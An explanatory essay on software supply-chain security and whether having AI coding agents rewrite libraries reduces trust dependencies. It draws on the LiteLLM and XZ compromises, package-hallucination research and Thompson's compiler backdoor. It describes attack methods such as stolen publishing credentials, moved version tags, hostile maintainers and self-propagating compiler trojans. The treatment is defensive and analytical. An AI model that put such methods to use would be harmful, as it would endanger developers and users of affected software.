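# Does model-regenerated code reduce or relocate software supply chain trust?

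## How programs depend on outside code, and what it means for a model to rewrite it

The software supply chain is all the people, code, tools and services that can affect what a finished program does. Programmers build most programs largely from libraries that strangers wrote, and an attacker can get in through any of them. Since about 2025, developers have also been able to have an AI coding agent write a replacement for a library, or for the small part of it that a program uses, often within minutes. This replacement is called regenerated code. It removes some of the strangers from the supply chain but adds the model, the data that shaped it and the company that runs it. The program may then require less trust than before, or just as much trust in different parties.

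### Libraries, registries and builds

A library is code meant for other programs to use for tasks such as handling dates or compressing images. It is called a dependency of any program that uses it. Programmers publish libraries as packages on a package registry, a public site that stores packages and lets people download them by name. JavaScript programmers mostly use a registry called npm, and Python programmers mostly use one called PyPI. A single command downloads and installs a package.

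The package usually has dependencies of its own, and the same command installs those and their dependencies too. A library installed only because another library needs it is called a transitive dependency. The developer never chose it and often doesn't know it is there. Rhodes, in *PyPI supply chain attack via litellm and the dependency risk problem*, estimates that a mid-sized machine learning project can easily have more than 200 of them. During a build, tools gather the dependencies and a compiler translates all the source code into machine instructions, producing the program that ships. Build tools can change that program just as libraries can, so they are also part of the supply chain.

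Installed code normally runs with the same permissions as the program around it, so anyone who installs a package relies on its authors and on everyone who can publish under its name, who may be different people. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* describes how, in March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to put poisoned versions of the Python package LiteLLM on PyPI while its public source code stayed clean. Rhodes points out that a project which accepts any version of a package above a certain number has also accepted every future release, from maintainers who may not have joined yet.

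### Trust, good faith and competence

In security, to trust something is to rely on it without checking it. A program's trusted base is the set of parts that must behave properly for the program to be safe, because nothing else checks them. Reputation doesn't determine which parts belong to it. An obscure maintainer's code is in the trusted base if nobody inspects it, while a famous company's code is outside it if an independent check would catch whatever the company got wrong. Other things being equal, a smaller trusted base is better, but size is a crude measure, because a party that can affect every line of a program matters more than one that can affect how it prints dates.

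People trust a supplier to act in good faith and to be competent. Good faith means the supplier has not planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour added on purpose. Competence means the code has few vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit, whatever their origin. Backdoors and honest mistakes can cause the same damage, but they need different checks. Ordinary tests and scanners have some chance of finding an honest mistake because nobody chose where to put it, whereas someone who plants a backdoor chooses its location with those tests and scanners in mind. A user therefore can't infer much about a supplier's good faith from a long record of few bugs, or about its competence from its obvious honesty. Stolen credentials involve both kinds of failure, because an honest maintainer fails to protect a key and someone else uses it in bad faith.

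Competence and good faith need adjusted definitions when applied to a model. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers learned from a vast collection of text and code called the training data. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can read them the way a programmer reads source code. A model's competence is how rarely the code it writes has vulnerabilities. Good faith is a property of the people who can shape the model or its output, whether by supplying training data, running the training or operating the service. It means that none of them has used that position to plant something malicious.

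### How a model rewrites a library

A small case from February 2026 shows the whole procedure. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, was training a model with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and computation than the usual formats. He was using torchao, a library that works on top of PyTorch, a much larger machine learning library. Looking through torchao's dependencies, Karpathy suspected that the feature he needed amounted to a standard PyTorch layer with some number conversions and three calls to an existing PyTorch function. gu-log's *TL;DR* (2026) describes what he did next.

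The first step in a rewrite is to give the model its inputs, which can be the original source code, its documentation, a specification, a set of tests, or some mixture. Karpathy pointed Claude, Anthropic's model, to torchao's source code and asked for one self-contained file with the same interface, so the rest of his program could call the new code exactly as it had called the old.

A model alone only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, lets it act. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, Rogge and Munger, 2026) describes the harness as the layer that assembles context, exposes tools, runs the agent loop and interprets the model's tool calls. The harness sends the model a task and some files, and the model replies with a request, perhaps to open another file or run a test. The harness carries out the request and returns the result,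 and the exchange repeats until the work is finished. Because the harness determines what the model sees and what happens to its output, it is itself part of the supply chain.

Claude wrote roughly 150 lines of code in about five minutes. The code passed tests showing that its results were equivalent to torchao's, and it ran 3% faster, for reasons Karpathy did not fully understand. It went into his own repository, which holds a project's source and history, so no outsider could change it by publishing a new version of torchao.

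The new "self-contained" file still calls PyTorch, so Karpathy removed one layer of outside code and kept the much larger layer underneath. Generated code can also bring in packages of its own, and an agent that removes one library but adds two has not shortened the supply chain. Models also choose these packages poorly. *Study warns AI software recommendations hide growing risk* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that only 20% of the AI-generated dependency recommendations examined by the company CleanStart were both valid and free of known vulnerabilities.

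By April 2026, the yoink plugin for the coding agent Claude Code had packaged the procedure. *Yoink functionality from dependencies and avoid supply chain attacks* (kstonekuan, 2026) explains how it works. Before rewriting anything, the plugin copies the original library's repository, generates tests and checks them against the original's behaviour. It then decides which of the library's own dependencies to rewrite and which to keep. Its rules keep "foundational primitives" however little of them the program uses. Testing the replacement against the original's results is a sensible way to get matching behaviour, but if the original has a flaw and a test records the flawed result as correct, the replacement must reproduce the flaw to pass.

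### Importing, copying and rewriting

A developer who needs a library's functionality can import the library, copy its source code into their project, have a model rewrite the code while referring to the original, or have a model write new code from a specification alone.

| Method | Whose code runs | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Importing the package | The library's authors' | Anyone who can publish the package |
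| Copying the source in unchanged | The library's authors' | The project's own developers |
| Rewriting with the original in view | The model's, following the authors' design | The project's own developers |
| Writing from a specification alone | The model's | The project's own developers |

Developers can copy a library into their own project without using a model. In *Integrating Dependencies into LLM-Assisted Projects*, Eidhof describes a colleague who pastes a library's files into his project and adjusts them as needed. Eidhof did the same with his own older code long before language models. "You start owning the code the moment you integrate," he writes. As the table shows, keeping a private copy is what protects against a poisoned future release, and plain copying already provides that. A rewrite also replaces the original text with new text by a different author, which is usually shorter.

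A developer who has the original code can require a rewrite to behave almost identically. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes an account of how the Ladybird web browser's JavaScript engine was ported to the programming language Rust with the help of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The developer steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts and required byte-for-byte identical output from the old and new versions. The port took about two weeks and came to roughly 25,000 lines.

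Writing from a specification alone resembles a clean-room implementation, in which programmers write new code without ever having seen the old code. Willison says that coding agents are extraordinarily good at "a weird version" of this. It is weird partly because, if the library is public, the model may well have been trained on its source. Leaving the source out of the prompt does not remove it from the weights. The library's original authors can therefore still influence the new code, although nobody can trace that influence to a particular line.

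### Who does this, and for what reasons

OpenAI has described using model-written code in place of an outside package. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) reports that a team that began with three engineers had Codex write every line of an internal application, about a million lines over five months. The program needed to run an operation over many items while limiting how many ran at once. JavaScript developers commonly import a small package for this, such as p-limit, but the team had Codex write a helper instead. Lopopolo's reasons are that the helper is closely integrated with the team's monitoring, has 100% test coverage and behaves exactly as the rest of the system requires. He adds that it sometimes took less work to have the agent reimplement part of a public library than to work around the library's opaque behaviour.

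Those reasons do not include supply chain attacks. The team also did not replace the outside author with a required human check. People may review changes, but agents do almost all of the reviewing. Codex also wrote the tests, and full coverage means only that every line runs during some test, not that every line is correct. By Lopopolo's account, then, the team no longer has to trust the author of a small public package, but it now trusts Codex to write, test and usually review the replacement code.

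Karpathy made the security argument in a post on X headed "Software horror", written on 24 March 2026 about the LiteLLM attack. He warned that any installation could bring in a poisoned package from deep in the dependency tree (King of Computer Media, *Karpathy Issues Stern Warning*, 2026, which reproduces part of the post). *Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack* quotes him as preferring to have a language model "yoink" functionality, meaning reproduce it directly in one's own code. He prefers this when the functionality is simple enough and it is possible to do so (weihaoqu, *litellm Supply Chain Attack*).

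Much larger rewrites are now affordable. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, rebuilt the runtime of its Copilot coding assistant as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who drove the work, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports his estimate that it took around $120,000 in model usage and roughly three weeks of his own time, and his guess that before agents a whole team would have needed a year or two. The team ported one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the work. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, the bundles of changes that developers submit for review, and mentions automated tests and human review. But no human read all 800,000 lines,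 as a heading in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes.

The old runtime was GitHub's own code, not an outside library. The team wanted to remove its dependence on Node.js, the software that ran it, so that other programs could embed the runtime directly. The project shows that cost no longer rules out rewriting even very large components. Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, made a similar move to Rust in July 2026. The new Copilot runtime, most of which agents wrote, is itself a harness that other agents use to write code. Microsoft's *Build Production-Ready Agents with the GitHub Copilot Harness and Agent Framework* (2026) offers it to other developers as the engine for their own agents.

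### Small libraries, and where the argument stops

Most of the public argument concerns much smaller pieces of code. About ten years ago, Nolan Lawson wrote blob-util, a set of JavaScript helpers for handling chunks of raw data, which still gets more than five million downloads a week. In *The fate of "small" open source* (2025), he declares the era of such libraries over, because importing one means "unknown performance, maintenance, and supply-chain risks", while a model will write the needed function on request. When he tried this with Claude, the result was close to his own code, which he found unsurprising, "since it was probably trained on it". Claude's version was wordier and contained a check he considered unnecessary, but it handled errors more cleanly. Lawson thinks the libraries still worth writing are large, inventive or niche ones, which a model cannot reproduce from its training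 data.

Willison (2025) had similar thoughts about his own tool s3-credentials, which creates limited access keys for Amazon's file storage. Models now write the necessary access policies so well that he doubts he would look for or build a library today. His example is riskier than Lawson's, because an access policy is security code and a mistake in it can expose private files. But the policy is only a couple of dozen lines long, so someone who knows the policy language can check it by eye.

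In *what is the point of libraries now that you can just generate them?*, Geoffrey Huntley, a software developer who used to raise money for open-source maintainers, starts from the fact that much software depends on unpaid volunteers whom companies, in his experience, will not fund. His rule, as Conffab (2025) quotes it, is that anything common enough to need a trustworthy npm package is also well represented in the training data, "and you can generate it yourself". He makes two exceptions. The first is projects that are valuable because so many people share them, such as the video software FFmpeg, the server-management system Kubernetes, React and PyTorch. The second is critical infrastructure, above all cryptography. Huntley has generated his own cryptographic code and calls the results comical. The code worked, but he would not trust it because he is not a cryptographer. He expects that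 a cryptographer with the same tools could produce something remarkable.

That last remark undercuts the general rule more than Huntley seems to notice. His cryptographic code ran, but he stopped because he had no way to tell whether it was safe. The same could happen with any code whose failures don't show in ordinary use, and how often a library appears in the training data doesn't affect whether a particular user can judge the result. The rule also concerns only the model's competence, so it gives no reason to think that nobody has tampered with the model.

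Two of Lawson's readers disagreed about the exchange of trust. Ralph Haygood called it preposterous to avoid a small library that millions of websites had used for a decade by relying on "a gigantic, continually changing statistical model", one known to be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that the model reads. Jim Shortz replied that he reads every line a model writes for him and makes sure he understands it, but never looks inside the hundreds of open-source libraries he has adopted unless something breaks.

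Haygood is right about the size of the new dependency, but his comparison leaves out that the model acts only once, when it writes the code, and that it produces ordinary text anyone can inspect. How much this helps depends mostly on whether anyone does. Someone who works like Shortz replaces code they haven't read with code they have. At the scale of OpenAI's application or GitHub's runtime, people read only part of the result, so much of Haygood's objection still applies.

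To make the question exact, let B be the trusted base of a program that imports a library, and let R be the trusted base of the same program after a model has rewritten that library.

1. Which parties are in B but not in R, and so leave the trusted base?
2. Which parties are in R but not in B, and so enter it?
3. For which parties in R could the user add a check that would catch bad faith, incompetence or both, so that the program no longer has to trust them for it?

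## Which supply chain risks a rewrite removes, which remain, and what is given up

The LiteLLM compromise of 24 March 2026, which prompted Karpathy's warning, is a good test of what a rewrite protects against, because LiteLLM's developers, the registry and outside researchers have all published accounts of it. LiteLLM lets a Python program call models from many AI companies through a single interface, so the machines that run it tend to hold valuable keys, which the attackers wanted. They got in through a different program that LiteLLM's users did not need to have installed.

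### How the attack on LiteLLM worked

That program was Trivy, a security scanner that checks code for known problems. Attackers broke into the Trivy project in late February. According to OSV's public advisory, *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the maintainers replaced their credentials after disclosing the breach on 1 March but did not revoke all the old ones at once, so the attacker may have used one that still worked to steal the replacements. On 19 March the attacker published a malicious Trivy release and redirected 76 of the 77 version tags on the plugin that runs Trivy in automated builds. A tag is a label that its owner can move, so even a project that requested a particular old version by its tag could receive the malware.

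LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes each release, ran the Trivy scanner without specifying a version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which also held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The compromised scanner could read these credentials, and on 24 March the attackers used them to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI.

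Both versions stole passwords and keys. Willison (2026) noted that installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the theft, whereas 1.82.7 did nothing until a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before the registry blocked the two versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a shorter window of about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's times are probably right, because PyPI did the blocking.

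People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and the malicious versions were installed about 780 times a minute. PyPI concludes from this that 40–50% of installations took whatever version was newest. Many of the people affected had never chosen LiteLLM and got it through another package. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend on it directly, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions. The figure of 2,500 in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) counts organisations whose credentials the malware may have exposed, not confirmed thefts.

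A developer who had replaced LiteLLM with direct calls to the two or three AI services they used would have had no LiteLLM package to install that morning. Two months later, attackers poisoned the official Python package of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM (2026) was unaffected because it similarly calls Mistral's service directly, through a general-purpose web library, and never loads Mistral's package. The web library is still a dependency, but LiteLLM needs it anyway for other services.

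Even if LiteLLM's team had rewritten every library inside LiteLLM, it could still have lost its credentials in the March attack, because the attack came through Trivy, which was never part of the finished program. Hoyt (2026) makes the same observation about tools used only during development in *Every dependency you add is a supply chain attack waiting to happen*.

### Six routes of attack

| Route | What the attacker does | Does replacing the library close it? |
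|---|---|---|
| Stolen publishing account | Uploads a poisoned version under the real name | Yes, for that library |
| Hostile maintainer | Gains a project's confidence, then adds a backdoor | Yes for later releases, but a flaw already in the source may carry over |
| Code that runs on installation | Acts before the program has used the package | Yes, once the rewrite is finished |
| Compromised transitive dependency | Poisons a library that another library brings in | Only if no remaining package brings it in |
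| Lookalike package | Publishes malware under an easily mistaken name | Yes for that package, but an agent can choose a wrong name for another |
| Compromised build tool | Alters the program or steals credentials during the build | No |

The best-known hostile maintainer, who used the name Jia Tan, spent more than two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that one unpaid volunteer had looked after, and became a co-maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor meant to let the attacker into Linux servers through OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor nearly five weeks later while investigating why logins had become about half a second slower. It had not yet reached the stable releases of most Linux distributions.

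OpenSSH does not need XZ, but several Linux distributions had modified it to notify systemd, the software that starts and stops services, when OpenSSH was ready. The systemd library they used for this also loaded XZ's library. Sending the notification takes very little code, and OpenSSH's developers wrote their own version by hand, which needs no outside library, and released it in July 2024. This is the kind of replacement Karpathy recommends. But an application developer who had an agent rewrite XZ for their own program would have gained no protection from this backdoor, because the server's login software would still have loaded the original.

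The effect is less certain when a model rewrites a library that is already compromised. Most of the XZ backdoor was in binary test files, and a script found only in the release archive activated it, so a model working from the ordinary source code would probably have left it out. But a hostile maintainer can also put a subtle flaw in the ordinary source code, and the model may then copy it as part of the design.

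A finished rewrite has no installation step, but producing it may involve installing the original library. The yoink plugin checks its tests against the original, so someone has to run the original at least once. That run should happen in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to credentials. Otherwise, the developer takes the risk they wanted to avoid.

Transitive dependencies cause more practical trouble. In August 2026 a worm called ChainDrop spread through npm. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, and TechRadar, in *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, disagree about its size. The attackers had hijacked GitHub accounts behind popular libraries, including flat-cache and file-entry-cache. Few developers install these two directly. They usually come with ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript for mistakes.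 An agent can write a substitute for file-entry-cache in minutes, but npm will keep installing the original with ESLint until someone changes ESLint or overrides that dependency.

### What stays in the trusted base

A rewrite does not change the developer's reliance on the compiler, which translates the regenerated code just as it translated the library. The risk from packages that nobody replaced also remains. They usually run in the same process as the new code, and in languages such as Python and JavaScript a malicious package can alter other functions, including the regenerated ones, while the program is running.

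The harness is also installed software, with its own dependencies and updates, and it often has access to more than the program does. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026 to software of this kind, an experimental platform on which AI agents wrote changes and submitted them to the company's repositories. In May someone accidentally published the platform's master key. The team noticed but never revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there that gave owner-level control of every repository.

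Eleven days later, in October, an attacker who controlled LiteLLM's official pipeline used it to build and publish a malicious version with a genuine signature. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system ties uploads to a project's own build pipeline, which protects against stolen upload tokens but not against an attacker who controls the pipeline. After the March attack, FutureSearch had argued that the system would have prevented it, and *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* called the system a complete answer to this kind of attack.

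The agents' platform held a token with far more access than proposing a change requires, so the attacker did not need to influence the model. A company that sets up agents to remove small libraries could easily make the same mistake.

Harnesses do come with some protection. On the day of the March attack, Anthropic introduced an automatic mode for Claude Code in which a second model reviews each action before it runs. The default rules discourage the agent from installing packages it chose itself or running code from an outside repository it has just copied, but they let it install anything the project already lists as a dependency. Willison pointed out that this would not have stopped the LiteLLM malware in a project that listed LiteLLM without a fixed version. He prefers a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict file and network access, because a model's judgement can vary between runs.

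### Packages that models recommend

When a rewrite adds packages, the model sometimes names one that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices that models keep suggesting the same nonexistent name can register a package under it and wait for someone to install it. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found that at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist.

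Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, gave four GPT and Llama models 439,138 prompts based on developers' questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. The models invented web domains, GitHub accounts and version numbers as well as packages, and they invented more when the prompt explicitly asked for outside components. Most of the build plugins they recommended did not exist. This is the most worrying result, because a build plugin runs where Trivy ran, often with access to publishing credentials. Asking the model to confirm that each package existed and then regenerate its code halved the rate of invented packages.

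Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested a current agent with access to the registry. Such an agent can look up a package name before installing it, which catches names that nobody has registered but doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name.

A real package can still be a bad choice if the model asks for an old version. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow and checked the package versions they chose against lists of published vulnerabilities. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks where it specified versions included at least one version with a known vulnerability. In at least 72% of cases, the vulnerability had become public before the model's training cutoff. The models mostly favoured popular releases that were 9 to 31 months behind their cutoff dates.

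A vulnerable library version doesn't always make the program vulnerable, because the program may never use the faulty part. Wang and colleagues found that telling a model to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, while giving it a list of versions from an outside source substantially reduced its use of vulnerable ones. They also cite an industry analysis of 36,870 AI-assisted upgrade suggestions, in which 27.76% of the suggested versions did not exist. A team that has an agent rewrite its libraries should therefore take the versions of any remaining libraries from a current database, not from the agent.

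In practice, AI tools seem to be adding more dependencies than they remove. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security. Sixty per cent said AI coding tools had increased the number of outside dependencies in their code, and 16% said the tools had reduced it. The gap is wide, but the answers are impressions, not counts, and the article's author runs one of the companies that sponsored the survey.

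### An application with 300 packages

Suppose an application uses 300 packages from 200 publishing accounts, and an agent replaces 120 of the small ones. All numbers in this example are assumed. Ninety accounts publish the 120 replaced packages, but 30 of those accounts also publish a package that the application keeps. Assuming none of the 180 remaining packages depends on a replaced one, only 60 accounts lose the ability to put code into the application.

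The team has not used a coding agent before. The harness it installs contains packages from 30 new accounts. One company publishes the harness, and another provides the model. The team relies on the registry's operator and the compiler's supplier throughout.

| Parties able to put code into the application | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that publish its packages | 200 | 140 |
| Registry operator and compiler supplier | 2 | 2 |
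| Accounts that publish the harness's packages | 0 | 30 |
| Harness company and model provider | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 202 | 174 |

The number of packages has fallen by 40% and the number of parties by 14%. If the team had already been using the agent for other work, the first column would also include the 32 parties behind the agent, and the number of parties would fall from 234 to 174, or by 26%.

Suppose that each party independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of attacking the application or letting an attacker through. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰², or about 18.3%, before the rewrite and 1 − 0.999¹⁷⁴, or about 16.0%, after it. But there is no reason to expect the harness company and the model provider to carry the same risk as the maintainer of a small package. If each of those two has a 2% chance, the figure after the rewrite becomes 1 − 0.999¹⁷² × 0.98², or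 about 19.1%, which is higher than before the rewrite even though the application depends on fewer parties. The risk is the same before and after the rewrite if each company has a chance of about 1.5%.

Nobody has measured these probabilities, and a large company may well protect its systems better than a volunteer does. The calculation also treats every year alike. A package's publisher can affect the code with each update, whereas the model provider can affect the 120 replacements only while the model is writing or changing them. After that, the team could remove the agent from its machines and keep the code. If the replacements average 100 lines each, they total 12,000 lines, which a determined team can read. The count of parties leaves out all of this, as well as the number of honest mistakes in the new code.

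### Fixes, advisories and other people's bug reports

When someone finds a flaw in a shared library, its maintainers usually fix it and publish a new version, and everyone who updates gets the fix. Regenerated code has no upstream project to supply fixes. But updates can also bring new faults. In July 2026, two LiteLLM releases introduced a fault that doubled or tripled some customers' daily AI spending, and LiteLLM fixed it within six days. Someone using a private replacement would have received neither the fault nor the fix.

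Losing the advisories is more serious, because the loss is easy to overlook. A scanner typically compares a list of the program's components with a database of advisories. The LiteLLM entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), identifies the affected code by the name "litellm" and the registry PyPI. If a model has rewritten part of a library and the developers have deleted the library's name from the list, the scanner can't match the rewritten code to the library's advisories. This is fine when the advisory concerns an attack on a publishing account, since the project no longer installs the package, but if the model has copied a design flaw from the original, the scanner won't report it.

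Ordinary copying has had this problem for years. Li and Gao cite earlier research that found insecure snippets from Stack Overflow in Android applications on a very large scale. In *VUDDY* (2017), Seulbae Kim and colleagues built a tool that recognises copies of functions with known vulnerabilities, even after common edits such as renamed variables. They used it to find unpatched flaws in widely used software, including the Apache web server and Ubuntu Linux. Such a tool relies on the copy resembling the original, so it may miss a flaw that a model preserves when it restructures the code or translates it into another language.

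A team can limit the damage by recording which library and version each replacement came from, then checking new advisories for that library. CycloneDX, a common format for component lists, has a field for a component's ancestors. Someone must still work out whether each advisory applies to the rewritten code, and with 120 replacements that could be recurring work.

When code is shared, other users can also find and report problems. PyPI received 13 user reports about the malicious LiteLLM versions, the first of them 79 minutes after the upload. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) was an early public warning, and Willison describes how Callum McMahon, who reported the malware, used Claude to confirm his finding. Few people outside a company will ever run its private replacement for a date library, so only the company or an attacker is likely to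 find the bugs in it.

AI has made this outside attention more valuable. In 2024 Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into a huge number of programs. SQLite's developers fixed it before it reached an official release. *Off Guard* (Shriki, September 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's source and found two flaws. One let an attacker get around a login check, and the other let a logged-in user take full control of the machine. Both received CVE numbers, so every LiteLLM user with a vulnerability scanner could learn about them from one team's work.

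The owner of a private replacement can run the same search, but has to pay for it and repeat it after changes. They may also have less code to search. The second flaw was in a feature for running custom safety checks, which a replacement containing only a few calls to AI services would not include. The Log4j flaw of 2021, which put a large part of the internet at risk, was also in a lookup feature that most programs using that logging library did not need. Leaving out unused features is probably the best security argument for rewriting, but agents often introduce new flaws. The argument is stronger when a program uses a small part of a large library than when it uses all of a small one.

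European law leaves responsibility for all this with the company that sells the product. The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act defines the manufacturer as whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A manufacturer must take care in choosing outside components, including free ones. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the component's maintainer and deal with the problem in its own product. It must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

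The manufacturer is therefore legally responsible both before and after a rewrite, and the model's provider does not become the manufacturer by generating some of the code. However, the manufacturer can often install a maintainer's fix for a library, whereas it has to produce its own fixes for regenerated code for as long as the support period lasts.

### Cheaper ways to reduce the same risks

Lock files provide much of the protection that people want from a rewrite, with less work. A lock file records the exact version of every package and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. Installation fails if the hash doesn't match. A project with a lock file from before 24 March would have kept installing the clean LiteLLM, and LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was unaffected for a similar reason. The moved Trivy tags showed that the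 hash matters as much as the version number. However, FutureSearch notes that a library author's lock file has no effect on the people who install that library.

Hoyt argues that more of the danger comes from updating a dependency than from adding it. Developers may examine a package when they adopt it and then let a tool install every later version with little review. He would turn off automatic updates and stay on old versions until there is a reason to change. That would have avoided the LiteLLM attacks, but it leaves known vulnerabilities in place, and a team that rarely updates may find each update harder. In the Linux Foundation survey that OpenSSF describes, the most common reason for delaying a fix was fear of breaking something.

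Waiting a few days before accepting a new version is a reasonable compromise. PyPI uses three days as its example, which is far longer than any of the malicious LiteLLM releases stayed online. According to Willison, most of the major JavaScript and Python package tools added or improved a setting for this delay between September 2025 and April 2026. Security fixes have to be exempt, and two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, already exempt them. A few days' wait would not have been enough against the XZ backdoor, which went unnoticed for nearly five weeks.

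The delay also works only if somebody checks new releases during the wait. People noticed the March malware because a bug in it made machines run out of control, and no user's machine would have shown that symptom if every user had been waiting. Security researchers scan new packages for PyPI without waiting for users to install them, so the delay would still offer some protection if everyone adopted it, but it would depend more heavily on how good those scans are.

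Plain copying, as Eidhof's colleague does it, also keeps out poisoned releases. Developers should copy from the source they have inspected, since in March LiteLLM's package on PyPI did not match its public repository. As with a rewrite, fixes stop arriving automatically, but copied code stays close to the original, so developers can apply upstream's corrections almost unchanged and tools like VUDDY can recognise old flaws. A rewrite is better when a program needs 50 lines from a library of 50,000 and those lines are too entangled with the rest to copy out.

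Before rewriting any dependencies, a team can check which packages it still needs. Programs often keep dependencies for features that developers have removed, and newer versions of a programming language often include functions that once required a library. Deleting an unneeded package removes its publisher's access without creating any code to maintain.

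## The compiler backdoor and the methods found against it

A team can delete its unneeded packages and read every line of its regenerated code without examining the program that runs, because the computer runs the compiler's output. A compromised compiler can add behaviour that appears nowhere in the source. Two security researchers described this problem in 1974, and programmers have since found good ways to check for it. A coding model also produces programs, so the compiler's history is a sensible starting point for judging one.

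### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler produces a file of machine instructions called a binary. People can inspect binaries, but this is very slow, because the compiler discards most of the names and comments and rearranges the instructions to run faster. Developers therefore review the source and assume that the binary does what the source describes.

The compiler is itself a program, usually written in the language it translates, so a C compiler may be written in C. Its developers need another compiler or language to produce the first version. After that, they can use the binary of version 5 to compile the source of version 6, and so on. Many also compile version 6 a second time with version 6 itself, so that the compiler benefits from its own new optimisations. Every compiler binary made this way descends from a long line of earlier binaries that hardly anyone has examined.

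### Thompson's three steps

Ken Thompson, who created Unix with Dennis Ritchie, showed how an attacker could use that line of descent. In his Turing Award lecture, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), he builds the attack in three steps.

He begins with a harmless puzzle, which is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Russ Cox, one of the developers of the programming language Go, gives a one-line Python example in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023):

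`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The text inside the quotation marks is a template for the whole program, and `%r` marks where the template itself belongs. The program inserts a copy of the template there and prints the result. Thompson needed two properties of such programs: another program can easily write them, and they can carry any amount of extra material, which they copy along with everything else.

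Thompson next shows how a binary can retain information that has been removed from its source. C programmers write certain characters as codes, such as `\n` for a new line. Suppose a programmer wants to add `\v`, for the vertical tab character, to a compiler. The compiler's source should contain a line meaning "when you read `\v`, produce `\v`", but the existing binary can't compile that line because it doesn't recognize `\v` yet. So the programmer first writes the character's number, 11, then compiles the compiler and installs it. The programmer can now replace the 11 with `\v` and compile again. The number is gone from the source, but every later binary contains it because each binary adds it to the next one it compiles. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

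The last step combines the two ideas. Thompson altered the C compiler so that when it compiled `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, it added code to accept a password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration. When the compiler compiled itself, this alteration used the self-copying technique to put both alterations into the new binary. He compiled this source once, installed the result and deleted both alterations from the source. The source was then clean, but rebuilding the compiler with that binary put the alterations into the new compiler, and rebuilding `login` with it added the secret password.

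Thompson said he had found the idea in an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. It was a 1974 security review of the Multics operating system by Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who later gave him a new copy. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints the review with a commentary. The review considers how a customer could remove a trap door, its term for a backdoor, that someone had hidden in a binary. Recompiling the whole system from source would remove it. But Karger and Schell saw that a trap door in the compiler could put the others back, and could also survive when the compiler was recompiled, because the compiler was written in its own language. They did not build one, but they thought it quite practical, with perhaps five times the effort of the attacks they had carried out, which had taken at most 257 hours in total.

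They did plant a simpler trap door, which they had made harmless, in the Multics development system at MIT. Honeywell, the manufacturer, then shipped it to the Pentagon. They hinted at the trap door in their report, but nobody found it until about a year after publication.

### Running the original code

In March 2023 Thompson told an audience that he still had the code for his backdoor and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Cox asked for it and ran it on an emulator of 1970s Unix. The backdoor consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, and was simpler than Cox had always imagined.

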